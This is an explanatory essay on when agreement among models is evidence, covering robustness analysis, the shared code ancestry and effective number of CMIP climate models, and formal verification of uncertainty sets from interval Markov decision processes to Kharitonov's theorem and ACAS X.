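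A scientist might think the choice of parameterization affects the result. The two parameterizations describe clouds in incompatible ways, so at most one of the simulations could then be adequate other than by luck. The target hypothesis is that both are, so its probability would be zero.

Another scientist might think that the choice doesn't matter, and that the simulations are either both adequate or both inadequate. The target hypothesis is then possible. But this scientist expects both simulations to give the same result, so no rival implies a different result.

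Finally, a scientist might not know whether the choice matters. Harris considers this very common, but argues that it doesn't help, because there is no plausible target if the choice matters and no plausible rival if it doesn't, so the scientist still can't have both.

Ryan O'Loughlin had already made a milder objection in 2021, arguing that comparing real climate models doesn't isolate and eliminate one rival explanation because the models differ in many ways at once, including their grids, their parameterizations and the processes they represent. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin 2023) examines why it is so difficult to trace the errors behind disagreements between such models. O'Loughlin's 2021 objection is to applying Winsberg's example to climate science as scientists practise it. If Harris is right, the example fails even in an ideal comparison where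 only the cloud parameterization changes.

### The undecided scientist

Harris's argument about the undecided scientist is mistaken. Someone who doesn't know whether the parameterization matters gives some probability to the target hypothesis, because it may not matter, and some to the rival, because it may. The two hypotheses can't both be true, but Schupbach's competition condition allows that. Similarly, Brown's pollen could not have been moved both by a vital force alone and, as Einstein's explanation held, by collisions alone. A botanist who didn't know which explanation was right could still take both seriously, and would have learned the most from testing powdered stone.

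The same is true of the climate scientist. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the first simulation's result depends on its cloud parameterization. If it does, she gives the claim that the real sensitivity is above 2 °C a probability of 50%. If it doesn't, she gives the claim a probability of 80%, because she has good evidence for the rest of the simulation. Her overall probability for the claim is therefore 65%. She then runs the second simulation, which she expects to give the same result only if the first result doesn't depend on the parameterization. If it does, her probability for the claim rises to 80%.

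This gain comes entirely from her greater trust in the rest of the simulation. If she trusted the cloud equations more than the rest, the figures might be reversed, with 80% if the result depends on them and 50% if it doesn't. Agreement would then lower her confidence in the claim from 65% to 50%, because it would show that the result came from the part she trusted less. Eliminating a rival explanation of a model's behaviour therefore doesn't always support the claim about the world. Harris is right that the claim needs support from a further premise about the models, and comparing them doesn't supply it.

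She is also right that agreement could be useful in ways other than eliminating rival explanations. In one of her examples, a detective questions people in a room, exactly one of whom witnessed a murder. If everyone names the same suspect, and the witness is honest and correct, that suspect is guilty. Yet the explanation for their agreement can't be that they all saw the murder, because only one of them did.

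Suppose that there are ten equally likely suspects and five people in the room, and that the four who saw nothing name a suspect at random. When the first person names a suspect, the probability that this suspect is guilty rises from 10% to 28%. It rises to 46% if a second person agrees, and to 100% if all five do. The corresponding argument for models is that as more of them agree, it becomes more likely that at least one of them is adequate. This resembles Orzack and Sober's case in which one of the models is known to be true, except that here a model only has to be adequate for the question.

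The argument's weak point is its assumption that the room contains a witness. If there is a 50% chance that it does, and everyone guesses when it doesn't, five matching answers raise the probability of guilt to just 55%. Harris accepts that the corresponding argument for models requires some justified view of which models could be adequate and how well the available models cover those possibilities.

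### Rivals that survive every comparison

Robustness analysis works best for ruling out a specific rival explanation, such as that one simplification produces the result. When many assumptions change at once, agreement between models is harder to interpret, because a different artifact could be producing the same result in each model.

The hypothesis that a shared idealization produces the result is a different kind of rival. Both it and the target hypothesis imply that every model containing the idealization will show the result, so no comparison among those models meets the discrimination condition.

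Ruling out one rival explanation also makes the remaining rivals more probable, including a shared idealization. Suppose a modeller gives a 30% probability to the target hypothesis, 50% to the result being an artifact of the cloud parameterization, and 20% to it being an artifact of a shared idealization. A second model with different cloud equations shows the same result, which eliminates the cloud explanation. The other two probabilities both double, to 60% for the target hypothesis and 40% for the shared idealization. A hundred more models with the same idealization would not change either figure.

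If Brown's successors had used only water, they would have faced the same problem, because something peculiar to water could have explained the motion. They avoided this by trying other liquids. Modellers can do the same by replacing the idealization, or by varying it across its whole range, as *Idealizations and Partitions* proposes for the depth of the sea floor. But they have to suspect the idealization first. Wade, for example, identified the assumptions common to models of group selection only after his beetle experiments had contradicted those models.

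Real particles also respond to causes that nobody has thought of. Molecules were moving Brown's pollen almost eighty years before Einstein explained how. A mathematician of Brown's time who modelled a grain in still water would probably have treated the water as continuous, without molecules. The grain would have settled smoothly or stayed where it was in every such model, whatever its shape, size or material.

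## How much do real families of models share?

Climate scientists know more than most modellers about what their models share. They run dozens of models on the same problem and can compare each one with observations of the present climate. Some have also traced which laboratories took code from which others.

### An ensemble of opportunity

A multi-model ensemble is a set of results from different models simulating the same scenario. The best-known ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which laboratories around the world run the same experiments, such as an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The most recent complete phase is CMIP6, and CMIP7 is in preparation. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, count more than 84 models from at least 43 institutions.

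Katzenberger and colleagues cite many studies in which the ensemble did better than individual models, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. But the usual margin of error for an average assumes a random sample, and the CMIP models are not one. Laboratories that had a model and wanted to take part sent in their results, which is why climate scientists call CMIP an "ensemble of opportunity". A pollster who interviewed whoever came through the door, including several members of the same household, would have a similar problem.

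A climate model is an enormous program, and a new group can save years of work by starting from an existing one. Norway's NorESM, for example, is based on the American model CCSM4, but has a different ocean component and more detailed chemistry. Groups that write their own code often use the same published parameterizations for clouds and other small-scale processes. They also check their models against the same observations, read the same papers and hire from one another. As a result, models with different names may look more independent than they are.

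### Tracing the family tree

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, looked for related models by grouping those with the most similar output, without examining any code. They compared how temperature or rainfall varied across space and time in simulations where nothing outside the climate system changes. Models from the same institution usually ended up close together, as did models with the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model.

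*Climate model genealogy* (2013) extended the tree to the next generation of models, CMIP5. The new models agreed better with observations than the old ones, but most were strongly tied to their predecessors. Knutti and colleagues warned that this interdependence "largely goes unnoticed".

But two models may produce similar output either because they share code or because both are close to the truth. In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) therefore reconstructed the code ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP. They worked mostly from scientific papers and the laboratories' documentation, because few laboratories publish their source code. They concentrated on the atmosphere because clouds cause most of the disagreement about climate sensitivity.

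Kuma and colleagues sorted the models into 14 families. Kuma (2023), presenting the finished study under the same title, counted 12 main ones. The number depends partly on where one divides the family tree. The two largest families, named after the American model CCM and the European weather centre ECMWF, have a common ancestor, but they were treated as separate because they split in the 1980s and have since become large and varied.

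Those two families and HadAM, which descends from a British model, supplied about 70% of model runs in CMIP6. The three largest families had supplied 52% in CMIP5 and 50% in CMIP3. Kuma and colleagues attribute a family's size largely to the availability of its code, so a large family is not necessarily a good one. Anyone can download the CCM family's code, and ECMWF licenses its model widely in Europe, whereas Canada's model has hardly spread beyond its own laboratory.

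Related models don't always give the same answers. All six HadAM models in CMIP6 had a higher climate sensitivity than the average, and all five in a family descended from a model at the University of California, Los Angeles, had a lower one. But the 17 CCM models and 14 ECMWF models were spread widely on both sides of the average. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian research centre, explains that each laboratory has to tune the parameters of a borrowed component to suit the rest of its model, which can change the results substantially. Researchers have to compare the models' errors as well as their ancestry to judge how much evidence their agreement provides.

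### How many models are there really?

Suppose that n models estimate the same quantity. Each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of c. The variance of the average error is then

[nσ² + n(n − 1)cσ²]/n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)c]/n.

If m models had independent errors, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)c).

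With 30 models and a correlation c of 0.3, m is about 3.1. A thousand such models would raise m only to about 3.3, because m cannot exceed 1/c. A shared fault limits the likelihood ratio in a similar way.

Researchers can't detect this from the spread of the models. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 °C, the average of these 30 has a standard deviation of 0.57 °C. But the error that all the models share shifts them all together, so it doesn't add to their spread. A researcher who treated the models as independent and estimated the standard deviation of the average from their spread would get about 0.15 °C, just over a quarter of the correct value.

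In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (manuscript 2010, published 2011), Pennell and Reichler made what they believed was the first explicit estimate of the effective number of climate models. They compared 24 CMIP3 models with observations from 1979 to 1999, using 35 quantities such as rainfall, cloudiness and wind, and mapped each model's errors for each quantity.

The models' error maps looked alike, and for most quantities the correlations between pairs of maps averaged between 0.2 and 0.6. For rainfall from December to February, even the model least like the rest had an error map that correlated at 0.52 with the average map.

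Pennell and Reichler then removed the part of each map that matched the average error, to see what else the models shared. They calculated the effective number from the correlations between the remaining errors, using the formula

M_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_M)²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_M²),

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations, which measure how much of the variation lies in each of M separate directions. If the errors are unrelated, all the λs are equal and M_eff is M. If the errors are identical, only one λ is above zero and M_eff is 1.

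The 24 models were equivalent to about 7.5 independent models. A different method gave about 9, using the fact that errors at two distant places often appear strongly correlated by chance when there are few independent models. By either estimate, a twenty-fifth model would have added only 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent.

When Pennell and Reichler left the common error in, the first method gave only three to four effective models. This figure is more relevant to whether a consensus is right, because a shared error cannot be detected from agreement among the models.

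Their formula measures how varied the models are, rather than how much their average gains from having so many of them. If every pair of models has the same correlation c, it reduces to n/(1 + (n − 1)c²), where the formula for averages has c instead of c². For 30 models and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 8.3 instead of 3.1. Both figures are called the "effective number of models", so a quoted figure means little without its formula.

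The study found that nine pairs of models still had significantly correlated errors after the common part was removed, and both models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. Yet leaving out six of these closely related models raised the effective number by less than 10%. Most of the similarity was therefore spread across the whole ensemble, among models from laboratories with no obvious connection.

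These figures describe models from the mid-2000s, and they concern errors in the average climate, which may not predict errors in long-term trends. No comparable estimate has become standard for the current generation, but Kuma and colleagues' counts allow a crude one. The three largest families contributed 32, 27 and 12 of the roughly 100 runs in CMIP6. If all the runs within a family were identical and different families shared nothing, Pennell and Reichler's formula would give about five effective models. The real number could be higher, because models in the same family often differ, or lower, because unrelated models can have the same errors.

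### The tropical Pacific

The surface of the tropical Pacific is warmer in the west, near Indonesia, than in the east, where cold water rises off South America. Most climate models in every generation up to CMIP6 imply that greenhouse gases should already have begun to reduce this contrast. Observations since about 1980 show that it has grown instead, because the west has warmed strongly and parts of the east have cooled. This mismatch matters well beyond the Pacific, since the contrast influences rainfall, hurricanes and the pace of global warming.

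One possible explanation is that a large natural fluctuation, of the kind the Pacific undergoes over decades, happened to hide the change that the models predict. In that case, the models might be right about the effect of greenhouse gases. The alternative is that the models share a fault.

Researchers separate the two with large ensembles, running one model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The average of the runs shows the model's response to greenhouse gases and other outside influences, and the differences between runs show its natural variability. If natural variability explains the gap, some runs should reproduce the observed trend.

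Byrne, Seager and Smerdon (2026), in *CMIP6 models cannot capture long-term forced changes in the tropical Pacific*, compared five sets of observations with 337 runs from 14 models. The models could not match many of the long-term trends, especially the more recent ones. The models that did match had excessive natural variability, which compensated for a response in the wrong direction. A match produced this way is poor evidence that natural variability caused the real trend.

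Planton, Vialard and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Variability Insufficient to Explain Recent Equatorial Pacific Trends*, found that only about 5% of simulations reproduced the observed strengthening, even after allowing for the possibility that models produce extreme fluctuations too rarely. They judged it very unlikely that natural variability alone was responsible. The probability that natural variability alone explains the trend is not the same as this 5%, because it also depends on how plausible a shared fault in the models was to begin with. The faults that climate scientists already knew about made one quite plausible.

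Lin and Watanabe (2026), in *North Atlantic influence reconciling model-observation discrepancy in the tropical Pacific warming pattern*, agree that the Pacific's own slow fluctuations can't explain the gap, and look to the Atlantic for part of the explanation. *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations* (2026) uses a statistical method to separate the observed record into a response to outside influences and natural variability. Its result suggests, by contrast, that natural variability does explain the gap. But the paper calls the question debated and acknowledges that its method can't settle it, because the method would count a response of the disputed kind as natural variability.

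The evidence now suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish what the models get wrong. According to slides published by the US National Academies, all the models failed to reproduce trends of 30 years or more ending in the last decade. The slides list several possible causes. Models tend to make the cold water along the equator too cold and extend it too far west, and they produce a second band of tropical rain that hardly exists in reality. They may also mix heat through the ocean incorrectly or misrepresent the influence of the Southern Ocean.

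Researchers can test such suspicions by changing the suspected part. When they adjust the American model CESM2 so that its average tropical temperatures are more realistic, its response to greenhouse gases moves towards the observed pattern. Sarah Kang and colleagues simulated the climate on a much finer grid than usual, with cells kilometres across. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Generation of Climate Models Sheds First Light on Long-Standing Pacific Puzzle*, the simulation reproduced the Pacific trend better, through processes that CMIP models don't represent explicitly. This result comes from one model, and Kang's group hasn't yet worked out which of the model's features is responsible.

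### What philosophers make of the agreement

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker considered three benefits that agreement among climate models might provide, each under its own conditions.

Agreement among models would make a hypothesis likely to be true if at least one of the models was likely to be right about it. It would justify much greater confidence in the hypothesis if it had a high likelihood ratio, meaning that the models would be much more likely to agree if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. It might also make a claim to have evidence more secure, meaning less likely to fail if one of its assumptions turned out to be wrong.

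Parker called her findings "disappointing". For interesting hypotheses about future climate, she could not show that present-day models met the conditions. The Pacific shows why the condition about truth is so demanding. Dozens of models agreed on the direction of a change there, but if they all shared a fault, none was likely to be right about it. Her conclusion covers only what follows from agreement. A hypothesis on which models agree may still have excellent support from basic physics or from observations.

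Elisabeth Lloyd defends climate models by arguing that varied evidence supports the causal core they all share, in which greenhouse gases trap heat. Each model combines this core with different assumptions about clouds, oceans and so on, many of which have observational support of their own, and the models then reproduce several features of the observed climate. She therefore doesn't see the shared core as a problem.

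Her argument is strongest for claims that depend mainly on the core, such as the claim that greenhouse gases have warmed the planet. It is weaker for regional patterns, which depend heavily on the surrounding assumptions. The models' shared ancestry also reduces the variety she relies on. If 17 models inherited their treatment of clouds from one ancestor, their successes test fewer than 17 treatments of clouds, even if each laboratory has since modified its copy.

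When agreement among models is a poor guide, Dethier blames the comparison of hypotheses that could both be true, not the models. But the contrast in the Pacific can't both grow and shrink over the same period, and the models still seem to have agreed on the wrong answer. This suggests that we still need to ask what the models have in common, though it doesn't refute Dethier, since good evidence sometimes supports a false claim.

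Harris and Frigg (2022), in their two-part review *Climate Models and Robustness Analysis*, describe the core idea as treating a hypothesis as well supported because a sufficiently diverse set of models agrees on it. They also give a more cautious rule, under which a hypothesis counts as well supported *only if* all the varied evidence agrees. The cautious rule only excludes claims on which models disagree, such as the exact value of climate sensitivity. It would not have excluded the claim that the Pacific contrast was shrinking. Treating agreement as a reason for belief requires an argument that connects agreement to truth, and the whole second part of the review is about whether anyone has such an argument. Winsberg's proposal to eliminate possible artifacts one at a time is one candidate.

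### Weighting related models

Climate scientists use the term "model democracy" for giving every model the same weight in an average. A laboratory that submits several versions of its model then counts several times. The simplest remedies give each institution or each country equal weight instead. But these treat an Australian model with British code as wholly separate from the British model it came from, and may give too little weight to a laboratory that has built two quite different models.

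Kuma and colleagues gave each family an equal weight and divided it among the family's members. They also tested a second method, which gives the oldest ancestors equal weights and divides the weight at each branch of the tree. If a model has two descendants and one of these splits into two more, those two each get less weight than the descendant that didn't split. Both methods gave similar results.

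In a simple average, climate sensitivity was 0.47 °C higher in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, an increase that had worried many climate scientists. Weighting the models by ancestry reduced the gap to 0.06 °C. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium puts the reduction in the CMIP6 average at about 0.25 °C. Part of the apparent rise may therefore have come from CMIP6 including more relatives of the most sensitive models. But the same weighting increased the difference between the generations in how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet before feedbacks act, from 114 to 186 milliwatts per square metre, so it didn't make them agree in general.

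Another approach uses the models' output. Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, in *A Representative Democracy to reduce interdependency in a multi-model ensemble*, proposed a scheme of this type. In a common version, the weight of model i is proportional to

1/(1 + Σ exp(−(d_ij/D)²)),

where d_ij is the distance between the outputs of models i and j, D sets how close two models must be to count as near-duplicates, and the sum runs over all the other models. An exact copy adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction, and a very different model adds almost nothing. If two models are identical and a third is very different, the twins get a quarter of the total weight each and the third gets half. Modellers often multiply this by a second factor that favours models with smaller errors in simulating the past.

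Statisticians can also estimate the dependence between models directly, as *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (2020) does with a Bayesian method that includes a table of the correlations between models, whatever their cause. How statisticians handle dependence can affect conclusions that matter for policy. For a scenario with moderate emissions, *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) put the probability of exceeding 2 °C of warming at 72% using 13 selected models. The probability rose to 85% with all 24 models that had the necessary data, including several variants of the same models.

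Each of these methods can bias the results. Kuma and colleagues point out that a laboratory may copy a model because it is good, so reducing the weight of copies can mean giving less weight to the best physics. Methods based on output may penalize two independent models that agree because both are right, and they tend to favour outliers. Giving more weight to models that match the past is also risky, because a laboratory can tune a model until its errors cancel, and those errors may no longer cancel in a warmer climate.

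There is also a limit that no choice of weights can overcome. Write each model's result as the truth plus a shared error b plus an error of its own, eᵢ. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the weighted average is

truth + b + Σ wᵢeᵢ.

The weights affect only the last term. Suppose the twins in the example above both give a climate sensitivity of 5 °C and the third model gives 3 °C. The simple average is 4.3 °C and the weighted average is 4 °C. If the true value is 2.5 °C, the weighting reduces the error a little, but no set of positive weights can bring the average below 3 °C.

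Pennell and Reichler's results suggest that this limit matters in practice, since removing close relatives made little difference to the effective number of models. Brown, Bischof and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Eyes on CMIP Model Biases*, list errors that have persisted through several generations of models. One is that the sea surface is too warm in the southeastern Pacific and Atlantic. They trace the excess warmth in the eastern tropical oceans to weak winds, too little vertical mixing and inaccurate clouds. Modellers can reduce such errors only by improving those parts of the models.

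## When does checking some models verify a property for all of them?

Climate scientists have to work with whatever models laboratories have built, but engineers trying to show that a machine is safe can sometimes describe every model they consider possible, then prove that the machine is safe in all of them.

Formal verification means proving that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property. The proof covers everything that can happen in the model, not just the cases someone tests. If engineers are unsure of a number in the model, they can replace the model with an uncertainty set, a model class containing every model they want the proof to cover. The property must then hold for every model in the set.

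Suppose a machine fails at each step with an unknown probability p between 0.01 and 0.03, and the engineers require that it fail within ten steps with a probability of at most 0.20. The probability of failure within ten steps is

1 − (1 − p)^10.

An engineer who tries p = 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020 gets 0.096, 0.140 and 0.183, so all three models pass. They pass only because their values of p are all below about 0.022. Every model above that value fails the requirement, and these make up 40% of the range. At p = 0.030, for example, the result is 0.263.

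Checking a few models can verify a whole set if a proof shows that the worst case must be among them. In this case, the probability of failure rises with p, so p = 0.030 must be the worst model in the set, and checking it alone would have settled the question for all the others.

### Computing the worst case

Most systems have many states and involve choices. In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action at each step, and chance then determines the next state, with known probabilities. An interval Markov decision process instead gives a range for each probability, often based on data. For example, if a machine failed in 20 of 1,000 independent trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for its failure probability runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%.

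*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation as a game. The agent chooses actions, and an imaginary opponent called nature chooses the worst probabilities for the agent within their ranges. A policy that is safe against nature is safe in every model in the set.

Imagine a delivery robot whose next move will take it to dry floor, wet floor or the edge of a staircase. From these places, its chances of finishing without an accident are 90%, 60% and 20%. The probability of reaching dry floor is between 0.3 and 0.6, wet floor between 0.2 and 0.5, and the staircase between 0.1 and 0.3. To find the worst case, start by giving every outcome its minimum, which uses up 0.6 of the total probability of 1. Then hand out the remaining 0.4, beginning with the worst outcome. The staircase gets 0.2 more and reaches its maximum of 0.3. The other 0.2 goes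 to wet floor, which rises to 0.4, and dry floor stays at 0.3. The robot's chance of finishing safely is then

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57.

With every probability at the middle of its range, the answer would have been 0.655. A program does the worst-case calculation for every action in every state, keeps the action with the best worst case, and repeats this until the values converge.

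This works because the chance of success is a weighted average, so its lowest value is always reached at a corner of the set, where every probability except perhaps one is at a limit of its range. For a step with 21 possible outcomes, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42, the set has almost 3.9 million corners. Sorting the outcomes from worst to best makes it possible to find the right corner without listing the others.

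The method assumes that each probability can vary independently, so it may include combinations that could never occur. Suppose a drone flies through two valleys, and the wind can make either one dangerous but not both. It crashes in one with probability q and in the other with probability 0.2 − q, where q depends on the wind and lies between 0 and 0.2. The total probability of a crash is then always at most 0.20. An interval model allows both probabilities to be 0.2, so its worst case is 0.36. A proof of safety in the interval model would still be valid, but engineers who use the model and need the crash probability to be below 0.25 would reject a drone that meets the requirement.

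Including such links between probabilities makes the set more accurate but the calculation harder. According to Suilen and colleagues, finding the worst case for a given policy is then NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for all large problems. Engineers can also use a finite list of models, such as one for each kind of building a robot might work in. The best policy may then need memory, because the robot can learn from experience which kind of building it is in.

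*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) extends verification to every requirement that can be written in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about time such as "whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually reaches a charger". It matters a great deal whether a range includes zero. If a robot leaves a corridor at each step with a probability between 0.01 and 0.5, it is certain to leave eventually, whatever nature chooses. If the range starts at 0, nature can keep it there forever by choosing 0. The paper shows that sets without ranges that include zero allow faster methods designed for ordinary Markov decision processes, while the others require methods designed for games. It also derives guarantees for ranges learned from data. These hold only with a stated probability, because unrepresentative data may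 produce a range that excludes the true value.

### Two safe models with unsafe ones between them

It is tempting to think that if a system is safe at both ends of a range, it must be safe in between. This is true of the failing machine but not in general. Consider two quantities, x and y, which measure how far a system has drifted from its normal state. Engineers call the system stable if every such disturbance dies away. In one model,

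dx/dt = −x + 4y and dy/dt = −y.

Here y shrinks by itself, and once it has nearly gone, x shrinks too. In the other model the roles are reversed:

dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = 4x − y.

Both models are stable. Their average is

dx/dt = −x + 2y and dy/dt = 2x − y.

The average has a feedback loop, although each original model has an influence in only one direction. If x and y both start at 1 in the average, each grows at a rate equal to its own size, so the disturbance increases exponentially.

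Written as matrices, the original models have rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1), and rows (−1, 0) and (4, −1). A matrix is stable if all its eigenvalues, the numbers that give the growth rates of its basic patterns of movement, have negative real parts. A mixture with a share s of one model and 1 − s of the other has eigenvalues

−1 ± 4√(s(1 − s)).

The larger of these is positive whenever s is between about 0.07 and 0.93, so the two stable models are at the ends of a line on which most models are unstable.

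For some families, checking the corners is enough. *A Complete Method for Checking Hurwitz Stability of a Polytope of Matrices* (2010) cites a proof that this holds if the matrices at the corners are normal, a class that includes all symmetric matrices. In a stable system with a normal matrix, a disturbance shrinks from the start, and the same is true of any mixture of such systems. The matrices in the example are not normal. In the model where y drives x, a disturbance that starts with x = y = 1 grows for a while before it dies away, and mixing can make that growth permanent.

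There is no such shortcut for matrices in general. The same paper cites a result that checking every face of dimension 2n − 4 is sufficient for a family of n × n matrices, and that checking faces of a lower dimension is not always sufficient. For 10 × 10 matrices, that means checking 16-dimensional faces, each of which contains infinitely many matrices. In *On the NP-Hardness of Checking Matrix Polytope Stability and Continuous-Time Switching Stability*, Gurvits and Olshevsky proved that deciding whether all mixtures of a given list of matrices are stable is NP-hard when the list grows with the size of the matrices. If the number of matrices is fixed, the problem can be solved in time that grows only as a power of their size.

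### When four polynomials are enough

One famous family needs surprisingly few checks. Engineers often describe a system with a single differential equation whose stability depends on the roots of a polynomial,

p(z) = a₀ + a₁z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

The system is stable if every root has a negative real part. Suppose that the engineers know only a range for each coefficient. In 1978 Vladimir Kharitonov proved that the whole infinite family is stable if and only if four particular members are. These take the coefficients at the low or high ends of their ranges in the repeating patterns

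low, low, high, high

high, low, low, high

high, high, low, low

low, high, high, low.

*Kharitonov's Theorem with Degree Drop* (Stefan, Welters and Elsinger, 2025) gives a short proof of the theorem that also covers cases where the highest coefficient may be zero. In the paper's example, a₀ lies between 10 and 21, a₁ between 46 and 50, a₂ between 38 and 40, a₃ between 6 and 12, and a₄ between 0 and 1. The set has 32 corners, but only four need checking. One is 10 + 46z + 40z² + 12z³, which is stable because its roots have real parts of about −0.28 and −1.53. The other three are also stable, so every polynomial in the family is stable.

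The reduction is possible because of what happens on the boundary between stable and unstable roots. The roots move continuously as the coefficients change. To go from a stable polynomial to an unstable one without changing the highest power, a root has to cross the line on which the real part is zero. On that line z = iω, where i is the square root of −1 and ω is a real number, and

p(iω) = (a₀ − a₂ω² + a₄ω⁴ − …) + i(a₁ω − a₃ω³ + …).

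The even coefficients affect only the real part of p(iω) and the odd ones only the imaginary part, so the two parts can vary separately. For each ω, the possible values of p(iω) therefore fill a rectangle whose corners are the values of the four special polynomials. At ω = 1 in the example, the real part ranges from −30 to −16 and the imaginary part from 34 to 44. A polynomial in the family has a root on the line only if the rectangle for some ω contains zero. As ω increases, the value of a stable polynomial turns steadily anticlockwise around zero, and the proof establishes that if all four corners do this, the rectangle never contains zero.

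The theorem assumes that the coefficients vary independently. In a real machine, one uncertain mass may affect several of them. The box of coefficients then contains combinations that no value of the mass would produce, much like the interval model of the drone. If the four polynomials are stable, the machine's equation is stable for every possible mass, but the machine may still be stable if one of the polynomials is not.

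Räz's proof of the Volterra principle used only properties shared by every member of an infinite class, so it covered the whole class without picking out special members. In both cases, mathematicians had to find a reason why no other member of the class could behave worse.

### Drawing models at random

When nobody can find the worst case, random sampling can still limit how much of a set is unsafe. Suppose that a fraction f of the models fail a requirement, and an engineer draws n of them independently at random. The probability that all n pass is (1 − f)^n. This is below 5% whenever f is greater than

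1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Three models are weak evidence even if they are drawn at random from the set. If all three pass, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that at most 63% of the set fails. That limit falls to 3% if 100 randomly drawn models all pass, and to 0.3% if 1,000 do.

In the example of the failing machine, 40% of the range of p fails the requirement. Three values drawn uniformly at random from the range would all pass 22% of the time, but ten would all pass less than 1% of the time.

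*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) uses a more general version of this idea, the scenario approach, which replaces an infinite set of cases with a finite random sample and puts an upper bound on the risk that a new case will be different. In one example, a drone carries a payload through a valley, and each day's weather gives a different model of the flight. The method samples weather conditions from historical data, checks whether the drone could fly safely enough in each, and gives a lower bound on the proportion of days on which it could.

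The number of samples needed does not depend on how many states or uncertain quantities the model has. One version of the drone example had 900 random parameters, and several thousand samples gave tight bounds across a range of test problems. This makes sampling attractive when a system is too complicated to compute its exact worst case.

The drone's operators know the weather and can choose a different route each day, but a robot that has to use one policy in environments it has never seen needs a stronger guarantee. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, provide one for when even the sampled environments are known only through data. They learn an interval Markov decision process for each sampled environment. They then combine the uncertainty about each sampled environment with the uncertainty from seeing only a sample,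 which gives a single bound on the risk that a policy will perform worse than stated in a new environment.

All these guarantees depend on how the sample was drawn. A hundred consecutive days in July, for example, are not independent draws from a year's weather. A small fraction of failures can also still matter. For a drone that flies every day, failing on 3% of days means failing about 11 days a year, possibly always in the same kind of storm.

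Checking hand-picked models gives no such guarantee. The engineer who tried 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020 could test a hundred more values between 0.010 and 0.020, and all of them would pass even though 40% of the range fails. Modellers usually choose models because they are plausible, familiar or easy to solve, and any of these features might make a model more likely to have the property. Without knowing how the choice relates to the property, nobody can calculate what fraction of the other models would fail.

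Random sampling also can't reveal a fault in the set itself. Every model of the failing machine assumes that p stays the same from step to step. If the machine wears out, so that p starts at 0.010 and rises by 0.005 at each step, the probability of failure within ten steps is 0.28, which is higher than in any model in the set. Even a proof about the whole set would not have covered this case.

### Collision avoidance in the air

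ACAS X is a system developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration to prevent collisions between aircraft. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It chooses the instruction using a very large table of scores computed from a Markov decision process. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with its developers to find out when those instructions are safe.

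They counted a collision as any approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each instruction they worked out a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the instruction will avoid a collision. They proved that these regions are safe with KeYmaera, a program for checking proofs about systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The proof covers infinitely many flight paths, because a pilot told to climb may climb faster than the minimum and may change acceleration at any time.

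As with the failing machine, checking one extreme case is enough to cover the others. Suppose a pilot in level flight reacts immediately, accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravitational acceleration and then climbs at exactly 1,500 feet per minute, the least that the instruction allows. Once the aircraft has reached that speed, its height gain t seconds after the instruction is about 25t − 39 feet. Any other response that obeys the instruction takes it at least as high. So if the intruder is flying level at the aircraft's original height, every permitted response puts the aircraft at least 100 feet above it after about 5.6 seconds. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses symbols for the speeds and accelerations, so its proof holds for any values that satisfy its conditions.

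The team then compared the safe regions with the instructions in the actual table at 648.6 billion points. Assuming the pilot takes three seconds to react, 97.7% of the points either had a safe instruction or had no alternative that the team could prove safe. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, a different instruction would have been provably safe. In one case the aircraft would have missed each other if the pilot had done nothing, but obeying "do not climb" would have caused a collision. The developers traced this mainly to inaccurate timing estimates in the table and began to correct them.

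Many of the 15 billion problem points were false alarms, because the proof assumed that the pilot would follow one instruction forever, while ACAS X can correct it later. The 2016 paper allowed for a follow-up instruction, which left between 32 million and 899 million problem points, depending on how quickly the pilot was assumed to react and how hard the aircraft might accelerate.

The 648.6 billion points don't cover the whole table, because ACAS X interpolates the scores between them. The best instruction between points may not be the best at any neighbouring point. Suppose "climb" scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "level off" scores 6 at both. Halfway between, "climb" and "descend" each score 5 and "level off" still scores 6, so ACAS X chooses "level off". The team therefore described the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification.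 Their proof of the safe regions applies to every position.

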